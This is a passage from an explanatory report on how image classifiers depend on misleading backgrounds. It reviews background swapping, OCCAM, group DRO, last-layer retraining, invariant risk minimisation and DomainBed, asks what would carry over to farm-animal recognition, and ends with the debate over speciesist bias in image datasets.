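| Unedited | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Pasted, same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Pasted, random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| Unedited, about four times as many | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 43.6% |

Training the third network on random backgrounds worked as intended. The network was equally accurate on suitable and random backgrounds, and did little better than guessing (11%) when given only the background. But its accuracy on unedited pictures was 12.7 points lower than the first network's.

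Most of that loss probably had little to do with ignoring the background. The second network also trained on pasted pictures, but with backgrounds that still indicated the class, and it lost 10.9 points. The main problem therefore seems to be training only on pasted pictures, whose cut-outs were sometimes poor. (Xiao and colleagues removed bad cut-outs only from the test set.)

Mixing in unedited photographs largely solves this problem. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applied background swapping to all of ImageNet and measured the effect of each refinement on a small vision transformer. Training with simple pasting gave about 32% accuracy, compared with 79.1% without pasting. Varying the object's size raised accuracy to 43.0%, and removing the original object from each new background raised it to 68.7%. Adding more and more unedited photographs as training went on raised it to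 81.2%.

The largest gain on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 6 points, but a ResNet-50 gained only 0.5, and two transformers that already trained with strong standard alterations gained nothing. Nauen and colleagues also report smaller background gaps on both ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal for all the transformers they tested, mainly because accuracy rose on the unfamiliar backgrounds.

### How AutoBackSwap works

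Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, present AutoBackSwap, a method that needs only a few hundred hand-labelled pictures. They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset by Sagawa and colleagues of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

One person first labeled 287 of the training pictures by dividing each into a 16-by-16 grid and marking the squares that contained the bird, which took a little over four hours. A small network then learned from these labels to estimate how likely each square of any other picture is to contain a bird.

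The second step uses two thresholds to separate the bird from its background. The cut-out includes only squares that the network rates as very likely to contain the bird, so that it contains little background. The background includes only squares rated very unlikely to contain the bird. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, a square rated 0.5 would be in neither.

Third, an image-filling network called AOT-GAN fills the hole in the background. Filling it with the picture's average colour instead lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

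Finally, the program rotates, resizes and moves each cut-out and pastes it onto a new background. It chooses the background by picking a class at random and then a picture from that class, so nobody has to label the settings. In the earlier hog example, 5% of hogs and 70% of the other animals were indoors. If the other animals are treated as one class, half the new backgrounds come from each class, so (5% + 70%)/2 = 37.5% of the pasted animals are indoors, whether they are hogs or not. Because the setting no longer helps predict the class, a weak view of a hog justifies an 83% probability that it is a hog in either setting, instead of 94% on grass and 26% indoors.

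### Does it work without any exceptions?

Roder and Schweighofer claim that AutoBackSwap works even if no training picture breaks the link between class and background. To test this, they trained on Waterbirds with and without the rare combinations (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 networks.

| Method | With rare combinations | Without them |
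|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO (focuses on the group with the highest loss) | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR (retrains the last layer on balanced groups) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's method from 2021 | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and DFR need examples from the rare groups, so they can't help when those groups are missing. The 2021 method also edits backgrounds, but it used the exact outline of the bird in every training picture, whereas AutoBackSwap used rough labels for 287 pictures.

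The result supports the claim, with a reservation about how the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate. They picked the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation pictures when training included the rare combinations, then reused them for training without those combinations. A developer who had no picture of a waterbird on land couldn't have done this. But the researchers tuned the other trained methods the same way, so the tuning doesn't explain AutoBackSwap's lead. When Roder and Schweighofer switched to a vision transformer without tuning the settings again, AutoBackSwap still scored 89.8% when trained without the rare combinations, and the next best method scored 45.5%.

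A more serious limitation is that Waterbirds itself consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. AutoBackSwap creates training pictures much like those in the test, so its score may overstate how well it works on ordinary photographs. The landbird pictures also supplied plenty of the land backgrounds that the waterbird pictures lacked. Swapping backgrounds within a collection could never produce a hog in a barn if no animal in that collection stood in one.

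The other two tests use AI-generated pictures. Spawrious shows four breeds of dog in six settings. In three of its six tasks, breeds swap backgrounds between training and testing, and the training data has no exceptions to its pairings of breed and background. AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy on these tasks from 81.1% to 92.6%, from 50.7% to 78.0% and from 51.3% to 64.3%. On the easiest of the other three tasks, where a tenth of the training pictures share a background across breeds, it did no better than ordinary training.

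Roder and Schweighofer made their own dataset, Spurious Vehicles, which has four types of vehicle in four settings. On it, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%, or to 90.1% when detailed outlines replaced the small network's estimates. None of the three datasets consists of ordinary photographs, so these gains may not carry over to real farms.

It also isn't clear that a developer should train a special model. CLIP, without any training on Spawrious, beat AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy on three of the six tasks, by 9 to 18 points. It scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds, probably in large part because of the class names. When Rubinstein and colleagues had a smaller CLIP model choose among the names of bird species, then sorted the species into landbirds and waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 83.6%.

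### Hiding the background with OCCAM

Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds from CounterAnimal's pictures with their own method, OCCAM, which edits each picture before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. A segmentation model outlines every object in the scene, and OCCAM makes a separate, enlarged picture of each one on a grey background. It then selects the picture most likely to show the main object and passes it to a classifier such as CLIP.

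Choosing the region is the hard part, and the researchers tried two main ways. One picks the region that best fits the true label, so it can't be used in practice, where the label is unknown. It gives an upper bound by estimating how well OCCAM could do if it nearly always chose the right region.

The other way needs no label. Five CLIP models classify every region, and OCCAM chooses the one with the lowest average entropy, which measures uncertainty:

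entropy = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that a model gives to class c. If a model gives one class 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69. OCCAM therefore chooses the region about which the models are most certain.

The table shows results for the same CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 network. UrbanCars shows cars pasted onto city or country scenes along with a second, misleading object. The background part of ImageNet-D has AI-generated pictures of objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool.

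| Test | Whole picture | Region chosen without the label | Region chosen with the label (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

When OCCAM chose segments without the label, it helped greatly on ImageNet-D but only slightly on Waterbirds, and it made CLIP worse on ImageNet-9. The segmentation seems good enough for these pictures. On Waterbirds, outlines of the birds drawn by people gave 96.7%, barely more than the upper bound. In a random sample of 100 pictures, using the label to choose a segment picked something other than the bird only five times.

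The best-known OCCAM result is 78.5% on ImageNet-D with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, compared with 73.3% for the chat model LLaVA 1.5. This comparison is probably unfair to LLaVA. The CLIP scores published alongside that result were computed using the true label, so the SigLIP score almost certainly was too, and LLaVA had no such help. Choosing without the label lowered CLIP's score on the same test by 7.6 points. If SigLIP's score fell as much, it would be about 71%, slightly below LLaVA's.

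### Segmenting a crowded barn

Most of these tests show one main object, often in good light, but animals in a barn touch and hide one another. *Automated Segmentation and Tracking of Group Housed Pigs Using Foundation Models* (Bi, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used general-purpose models to find and outline young pigs kept in pens of ten. The models found pigs well in daylight, but less well when pigs hid much of each other and in infrared pictures taken at night.

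In one-minute daytime videos, the system outlined and followed the pig without any error in more than 80% of 4,927 tracks, many of which were of the same pigs. Most errors were poor outlines or two labels on one pig, and many of the poor outlines came from pigs in close contact. Corrections based on the known pen boundaries and number of pigs improved this result, but a general classifier given a photograph of an unfamiliar barn would not have that information.

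Segmentation tools have similar trouble with cattle. *Automated Re-Identification of Holstein-Friesian Cattle in Dense Crowds* (2026) reports that Grounded SAM, which Nauen and colleagues used to cut objects out of ImageNet images, struggles to outline individual cows in a dense group without retraining. Another model, OWLv2, separated the cows better, so the choice of tool matters. In an example from *A Computer Vision Pipeline for Individual-Level Behavior Analysis* (2025), one program merged three overlapping cows into a single outline while another kept them apart.

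Merging three cows into one outline may do little harm when the task is to name the species, because the outline still shows cows. Outlines that cut off part of the animal do more harm. Nauen et al. and Roder and Schweighofer both found that accuracy fell sharply when outlines were too small but barely changed when they were somewhat too large.

OCCAM discards any region that covers at least six of eight points around the picture's edge, treating it as background. If it outlines a flock of hens as one region that fills the frame, it could therefore discard the whole flock. If it outlines the hens separately, it discards any that occupy less than a thousandth of the picture. And when it chooses the region that the models classify with the highest confidence, it may choose a crate or a wire fence, since both are ImageNet classes.

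Crowded barns are also a poor source of new backgrounds. Nauen and colleagues discard a background if the program has to invent 80% or more of it, which would exclude many pictures of packed sheds. If the program removes only some of the pigs, a sheep pasted into the scene will stand among the remaining pigs, and the image will be labeled "sheep". The jump from 43.0% to 68.7% in Nauen and colleagues' experiment shows how much harm such leftover objects can do.

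Replacing the background therefore looks more practical for barn photographs than removing it. A developer could cut single animals out of clear pasture photographs and paste them into photographs of empty barns. Nobody would have to outline animals in a crowded pen, and the classifier would not need segmentation when in use. The training images would still lack crowding unless the developer pasted several animals into the same photograph.

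### What background edits leave out

Rough edges seem to be a small problem in training. Smoothing them added only 0.1 points in Nauen and colleagues' experiment, although they made this change after mixing in unedited pictures, which may already have reduced the harm.

Size is harder to handle. OCCAM enlarges every region, so a distant hen and a nearby one fill about the same area. This helps if the hen was too small for the classifier, but it adds no detail to a blurred shape and removes any clue from the animal's size relative to a trough or rail. AutoBackSwap's random resizing also trains a model to give size less weight.

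The surroundings may be most useful when the animal is hard to see, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and dark barns contain many such animals. AlphaCLIP offers a compromise by focusing on a chosen region while still receiving the whole picture. On ImageNet-9, when the region was chosen without using the true label, AlphaCLIP's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.2%, while hiding the background lowered ordinary CLIP's accuracy. But AlphaCLIP gained less than ordinary CLIP when the region was chosen well. When the true label was used to choose the region, AlphaCLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.1%, compared with 96.0% for CLIP with the background hidden.

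Neither method changes the animal itself, and Roder and Schweighofer warn that AutoBackSwap does not address misleading features of the object. A free-range pig pasted into a barn still looks like a free-range pig, so a classifier that ignored backgrounds could still do worse on pigs that live in barns.

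## Can a different training objective reduce dependence on the background?

A different training objective can greatly reduce the errors that misleading backgrounds cause if someone supplies examples of animals in unusual settings. The strongest evidence comes from Waterbirds, the artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The evidence from natural photographs is much weaker, and well-tuned ordinary training is hard to beat on them.

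### How Waterbirds works

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 from two existing collections. One supplied photographs of birds with an outline of each bird, and the other supplied scenes. The researchers sorted the species into landbirds and waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards), then pasted each bird onto water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier only has to answer "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, about 95% of each type have the matching background:

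| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half of each type of bird is on land and half on water, so the accuracy estimates for the rare combinations are reasonably precise. But the published averages weight the groups by their share of the training set. Landbirds on land count for 73% of the average and waterbirds on land for only 1.2%, which is why the average for ordinary training looked so much better than the 60.0% on its worst group.

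Other experiments with ordinary training have scored higher than that 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues got 63.7% after trying more settings, and later papers report 72.6% and 74.9% for the same type of network. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers is therefore little evidence that one method is better.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest change is to multiply each image's loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups:

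(1/n) × Σ w(gᵢ) × loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), with w(g) = n / n_g

Here gᵢ is the group of image i, and n_g is the number of training images in group g. Each image of a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as each image of a landbird on land. All four groups have the same total weight, so the background no longer indicates the type of bird. Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by drawing images from each group equally often. Their sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 95.1%.

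Equal weights don't guarantee equal errors, because some groups are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the images in g

The aim is to do well on any mix of the groups. The loss on a mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

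The training program keeps a weight for each group. When it draws an image, it multiplies the weight of that image's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. If η is 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by 22% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%. Training therefore concentrates on the groups that the model still gets wrong. With well-chosen settings, accuracy reached 91.4% on the worst group and 93.5% on average.

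The training settings matter because a large network can memorise the exceptions. The training loss is then almost zero for every group, so group DRO has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
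| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training much worse. A network that can't fit every image has to get some wrong, and errors on 56 waterbirds barely affect the average.

Small groups tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing, so a further refinement adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so group DRO gives the waterbirds more weight. In the version with a strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

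A simpler method than Group DRO may be enough for Waterbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for ordinary training on a random subset with groups of equal size. The smallest group has 56 images, so that subset has only 224, less than 5% of the training set. Breaking the link between bird and background improved worst-group accuracy more than using 20 times as many images did, at least for a network already trained on ImageNet.

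### Finding the exceptions automatically

Reweighting, group DRO and equal-sized groups all require someone to label the background of every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this work by using a first network's mistakes to find the exceptions. They train that network in the ordinary way but stop before it can memorise them. The training images that it gets wrong form an error set, E. They then train a second network, counting each image in E λ times:

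λ × Σ loss(images in E) + Σ loss(all other images)

This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7% and lowered the average from 97.3% to 93.3%.

The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up only 19.1% of the set. The published ratios imply that about half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background should have helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified these birds because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images. Just Train Twice therefore corrects an imbalance between the classes as well as the influence of the background. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%), so the mix of groups mattered more than which images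 were in it.

A developer still needs some background labels to choose λ and the length of the first round of training. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. Using background labels for just 119 validation images (images set aside for choosing settings) was enough to raise it to 86.9%, and using half as many gave 76.0%. If those 119 images had the usual mix of birds and backgrounds, only about 14 showed a waterbird on land.

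### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the earlier layers often represent the object well, but the last layer gives too much weight to the background. To test this, they trained networks on four versions of Waterbirds, then measured worst-group accuracy on birds in scenes and on birds on a plain grey background.

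| Training images | Tested on scenes | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background did very badly on scenes, but it was almost as good as the others when the background was removed. It could evidently tell the birds apart, but in scenes the background influenced its predictions more than the bird did.

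These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has many birds, so they may have learned useful features there. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results with networks that had no earlier training. Their pictures, like those of Shah and colleagues, had a simple digit above a more complex image. They could usually recover the complex feature from the network even when its answers depended entirely on the digit. The exception was the hardest case, in which the digit always matched the class and the complex image showed a car or truck.

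The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned from Waterbirds that waterbirds go with water, yet it lost 20 points when scenes appeared. Some of the harm therefore probably comes from unfamiliar or distracting scenery rather than from a learned association. A barn in the background could cause errors in the same way.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts with ordinary training on all the images. The developer then replaces the last layer with a new one trained on a small set in which every group is the same size. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues took this set from the validation images, trained the new layer on ten random balanced subsets, and averaged the results. Accuracy was 92.9% on the worst group and 94.2% on average. Retraining takes minutes because the rest of the network stays fixed.

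DFR also helped on ImageNet-9. With a new last layer trained on unedited photographs, an ImageNet network scored 92% on objects on black backgrounds and 86% on objects on random backgrounds. Training that layer on objects on random backgrounds instead improved both scores substantially. Training it on both kinds of image kept accuracy on unedited photographs almost unchanged.

The balanced images should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images worked less well. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, similarly trains the features on one part of the data and the last layer on another. The balanced set must also contain the rare groups. DFR therefore failed when Roder and Schweighofer tested it without mismatched birds, even though a network can learn good bird features without them.

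### Comparing environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) propose a training method that requires the developer to know which environment each image comes from, such as a country or a camera, but doesn't require background labels. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies, but the cows themselves look the same in both countries. The method looks for features that make the same classifier the best possible one in every environment.

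The practical version minimises

Σ over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

where Φ is the model's score for an image, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the score. If the model's confidence is right for an environment, making all its scores slightly larger or smaller doesn't reduce the loss, so the slope is zero. If the model is overconfident or underconfident there, the slope is not zero and the penalty grows.

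Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label indicated whether the digit was below five, but they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit matched the label in 75% of images. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

A rule that uses only the colour does best on the combined training data with a confidence of 85%, which is 5 points too high in one environment and 5 too low in the other. The score for 85% confidence is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, so the slopes are 1.73 × 0.05 = 0.087 and −0.087, and the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A rule that uses only the digit, with a confidence of 75%, has no penalty, but its loss summed over the two environments is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour rule. The digit rule therefore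 has the lower total only if λ is above about 19.

With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. With the new method, it was 70.8% on the training data and 66.9% on the test data, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy that a network reached when the images had no colour.

The method needs environments that differ. If the colour had agreed with the label in 85% of the images in both, the colour rule would have had no penalty. Photo collections that all favour outdoor pigs to the same degree would be equally uninformative. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that the method works covers only linear models and requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of input features and r is the number of independent features that the model keeps. With d = 100 and r = 50, that is about 52. Two were enough for the coloured digits, but the paper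 has no test on natural photographs.

### The challenge from DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods, including ordinary training, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation, under the same conditions. Their test, DomainBed, has seven datasets, among them the coloured digits and Beery and colleagues' camera traps. They trained each model on several domains, such as a few cameras, and tested it on one left out of training. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training performs as well as the best alternatives.

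They also compared ordinary training with the best earlier results. Ordinary training scored 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 67.5% against 65.5% on the household objects of Office-Home. This comparison is less fair, because they used a ResNet-50 and many earlier studies of PACS used the smaller ResNet-18. But it supports their broader argument that other choices can matter as much as the training objective.

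In DomainBed, group DRO treats each domain as one group, so it can give more weight to a difficult camera but not to a rare pairing of animal and background. DomainBed also tests on an entirely new domain, whereas the Waterbirds test set contains the same four groups as the training set, in different proportions. Reweighting may work well when the training set includes examples of the rare pairing, but do little to prepare a model for a new place.

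The two also differ in how researchers choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. They tried choosing by accuracy on spare images from the training domains, on a training domain left out of training, and on the test domain itself. They don't consider the last rule valid for a benchmark, since a real user has no such images. Yet research on Waterbirds usually does something close to it, because the validation images have the same balance of backgrounds as the test images. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a real validation set would probably be as skewed as the training set. The fall from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice shows how much the choice of rule can affect results.

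The later paper *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) tests a newer method in DomainBed against 18 others. It reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds produced different settings from those behind its published results. The mismatch makes the results harder to check but doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong. Trying only 20 combinations of settings may also favour ordinary training, which has fewer settings to get right.

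Research on last layers could reconcile the findings. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a later study by Izmailov and others, which found that features from ordinary training were about as good as those from group DRO. If so, a new objective for the whole network would add little. Most of the benefit would come from training the last layer on some examples from the new setting, which DomainBed's rules forbid.

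### Background-invariant vision-language models

Last-layer retraining suits vision-language models because a developer can leave the image network unchanged and train a small classifier on the numbers the network produces for each picture. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) go further and alter the image network once, before anyone trains it for a particular task.

They start from the idea that the list of numbers a model produces for a picture is roughly the sum of one list for the object and another for the background. They tested this on 300,000 pictures of objects pasted onto scenes. A score of 1 means that the sum points in exactly the same direction as the list for the whole picture. SigLIP 2 scored about 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for similar networks trained on ImageNet. These scores are hard to interpret because such models give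 all natural images somewhat similar lists. If any two unrelated pictures had a similarity of 0.7, the score would be 0.76 even if the picture's list were not the sum of the other two.

Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training, has two steps. First, they paste one object onto many random backgrounds and average the lists that the original model produces. The backgrounds' contributions largely cancel out, leaving an "anchor" that mostly represents the object. Second, they paste the object onto new backgrounds and train a copy of the model to produce a list close to the anchor every time, by minimising

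loss = 1 − cos(f(x), a)

where f(x) is the copy's list for picture x, a is the anchor, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with and without mismatched birds in the final classifier's training set. The control in the fourth row used the same pasted pictures as the new method but standard supervised training on class labels.

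| Method | CLIP, with mismatched birds | CLIP, without | SigLIP 2, with | SigLIP 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer, ordinary training | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then averaging old and new weights | 67.0% | 22.0% | 67.3% | 21.7% |
| DFR | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Same pasted pictures, ordinary objective | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Background-invariant pre-training | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

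When the training set includes mismatched birds, the new method is only about one point better than DFR, which is much simpler. The new method's advantage is that it hardly needs those birds. Zaazou and Thomas believe theirs is the first method to exceed 90% without any mismatched birds in the training set, though Roder and Schweighofer's background-swapping method reached 92.2% in a paper from the same year.

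Both methods artificially add what the training set lacks. The pasted pictures here combine birds and scenes from the same two collections as Waterbirds, so the image network's training includes waterbirds on land even if the final classifier's does not. Ordinary training on the pasted pictures accounts for 47 points of CLIP's gain, and the new objective adds another 20.

A model can also do well on pasted pictures but poorly on real ones. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the anchors with two arbitrary targets, one for each type of bird. The model's worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on pasted pictures, but only 11.7% on a test with real ones.

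With proper anchors, the improvement carried over to natural photographs. On two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the original image networks. Zaazou and Thomas also used NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by context, to train classifiers on cars always on grass and trucks always on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP, even though the pasted pictures had included no trucks. This suggests that the method can help with kinds of object missing from the pasted pictures, as long as they resemble kinds that were included.

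These tests involve only two classes, and the researchers deliberately made the link between class and background perfect. Real collections usually contain some exceptions to such a link, and an ImageNet model must distinguish 1,000 classes, so the gains in everyday use could be much smaller.

The method needs few cut-out objects. With 50, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds, accuracy stayed within 3% of the result with about 5,000. Using rectangular boxes instead of outlines lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The altered network becomes worse at recognising scenes, which matters if the same model must also report whether an animal is indoors.

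The method raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 72.1% without any training for the final task. Better class names may achieve as much, since Rubinstein and colleagues used them to reach 83.6% with an unaltered CLIP model, although that model was larger.

### What would carry over to farms?

None of these experiments includes farm animals, and farms differ from Waterbirds in ways that affect each method.

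Missing context labels are probably the easiest problem to solve. A chat model could sort ImageNet's hogs into indoor and outdoor pictures, since GPT-4o made few errors when it did this for Sheng and colleagues' artificial farm scenes. Group DRO can also work with imperfect labels. When Sagawa and colleagues classified celebrities' hair colour, they replaced the relevant label, gender, with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant labels. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with these labels, 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training.

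The number of hog pictures taken in barns matters more. If 5% of ImageNet's roughly 1,300 hog pictures were indoors, there would be about 65, slightly more than the 56 waterbirds on land, and reweighting or DFR could use them. Reweighting would not help if there were none. Just Train Twice might also pick out the wrong pictures. ImageNet's hog class includes dead and dismembered pigs, which the first network would probably misclassify too, so the second network's training could emphasize slaughter scenes.

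Group DRO has a different weakness if animals are inherently harder to recognise in barns. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.6 for hogs in barns, because many pictures are dim, and 0.1 for hogs on grass. Group DRO would keep prioritising the barn pictures, and could let the loss on grass rise to almost 0.6 if that slightly reduced the loss in barns. Arjovsky and colleagues note that subtracting a suitable baseline from each environment's loss prevents this. But choosing the baseline requires knowing how hard the barn pictures are, which the hen and pig experiment did not establish.

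Developers usually know which farm a picture came from, but they cannot usefully treat each farm as a separate environment for invariant risk minimisation. A pig farm contains only pigs, so the best classifier there always answers "pig", and the best one on a chicken farm always answers "hen". No informative classifier is best on both. The developer would need environments that each include several species, such as all the farms in one country, and the link between species and housing would have to vary between them.

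The same problem affects a balanced set for DFR. Pictures of pigs in pig barns and hens in hen houses would train the new last layer to associate farrowing crates with pigs and perches with hens. Balanced groups would require pictures of pigs in hen houses, which hardly exist unless they are made by pasting. A developer can more realistically balance broad settings, such as indoors and outdoors, and accept that the classifier will still associate some fittings with each species. If the developer has a few dozen labelled indoor pictures of each species, DFR is probably the best method to try first, because it is quick and leaves the original network intact for comparison. Otherwise, the developer would have to make such pictures by pasting, and background-invariant pre-training seems to make better use of pasted pictures than ordinary training does.

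## Is the farm gap an unfair bias, and what harm could it do?

No one has shown that the gap harms animals or misleads consumers, and much of the case for calling it unfair depends on such harm. The dispute involves three claims, and accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the next: that classifiers recognise animals less well in factory farms than in fields, that unrepresentative training pictures cause the difference, and that the difference is morally objectionable. For example, many ImageNet models fail to recognise a chair lying on its side, probably because most of their training pictures show chairs upright, but this failure doesn't wrong anyone.

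### From training pictures to consumers

Hagendorff and colleagues start from a moral principle that Singer has long defended, that similar interests deserve equal weight whatever the species. They call it speciesism to give an animal's interests less weight merely because of its species. Pigs and dogs have similar capacities to suffer, so on this view it is unjust to confine pigs in crowded sheds while treating dogs as family. The rest of their argument has four steps:

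1. Most farmed animals live in factory farms.
2. Popular image collections show them mainly in fields.
3. AI systems trained on these collections pass on the false picture.
4. The false picture keeps people from making informed choices about buying meat, eggs and milk.

The first step is well supported for pigs in industrialised countries. The second rests on example pictures and a small count of captions.

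The third is a larger inference than it seems. A classifier only outputs names, so it can spread the false impression only if another program uses its answers to choose which pictures people see. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that image search engines do this, though they acknowledge that these engines use many signals. They write that "one can assume" the results are idealised, but they did not test any search engines.

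For the fourth step, they cite research showing that people remember pictures better than words. Pictures might therefore influence shoppers, but this research doesn't show that search engine pictures change what people believe about farms or what they buy.

The argument also depends on what a model should show. Hagendorff and colleagues distinguish the world as it is from the world as it should be, and generally want developers to aim for the latter, so that AI systems don't repeat prejudices just because they are common. They make an exception for farm pictures. They think roaming freely is closer to how pigs should live, but they still want image models to reflect the crowded sheds, because pleasant pictures help to hide those conditions.

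This exception is consistent only if the pictures really have that effect on viewers, which is a factual question. If pictures of pigs in fields instead made people expect better conditions and object more strongly to sheds, the same reasoning would favour keeping the pictures.

### Arandjelović's objections

Arandjelović, who suggested that animals are harder to recognise in barns, also disputes the ethical argument. In *Apropos of "Speciesist bias in AI"* (2023), he argues that researchers collected ImageNet and similar datasets to test how algorithms cope with technical problems such as clutter and changes of pose, not to portray farming or to train systems for any particular use. He adds that Hagendorff and colleagues undermine their own complaint by conceding that developers of factory-farm systems train them on pictures from such farms.

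This defence is reasonable for the people who built the datasets, but less so for developers who use them for other purposes. Many developers start with a network trained on ImageNet, as Beery and colleagues did for their wildlife cameras, and the intentions of ImageNet's makers don't change what that network has learned. More photos of crowded barns would also improve a dataset meant to test how well algorithms handle clutter.

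Arandjelović also points out that image collections leave out many common human activities, including sex, defecation, torture and self-harm. He argues that if it is wrong to show farmed animals unrepresentatively, these omissions must be wrong too. In their 2023 reply, the four researchers answer that leaving out torture is unlikely to make people care less about it, whereas idealised pictures of farms discourage people from tackling the problems of factory farming. For the claim about farms, they cite a book chapter on the cultural dominance of meat.

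The two cases also differ in what a model learns. ImageNet has a class for hogs, so a model trained on it learns what hogs look like and where they appear. A model trained on no pictures of torture learns nothing false about where torture happens. A closer parallel involving people would be a "kitchen" class with pictures only from wealthy homes.

His third objection is that the gap is no evidence of speciesism if barns are harder for computer vision. He calls the researchers' conclusions "wholly prejudicial" for ignoring this possibility. They reply that the gap could be ethically problematic even if barns are harder, and that knowing its cause would make it easier to fix.

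The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Arandjelović disputes that unrepresentative pictures cause the gap, while the reply argues that the gap is objectionable whatever its cause. The reply may be right, but it doesn't support the original paper's statement that the models had learned a myth, which would be false if dim light explained the whole gap.

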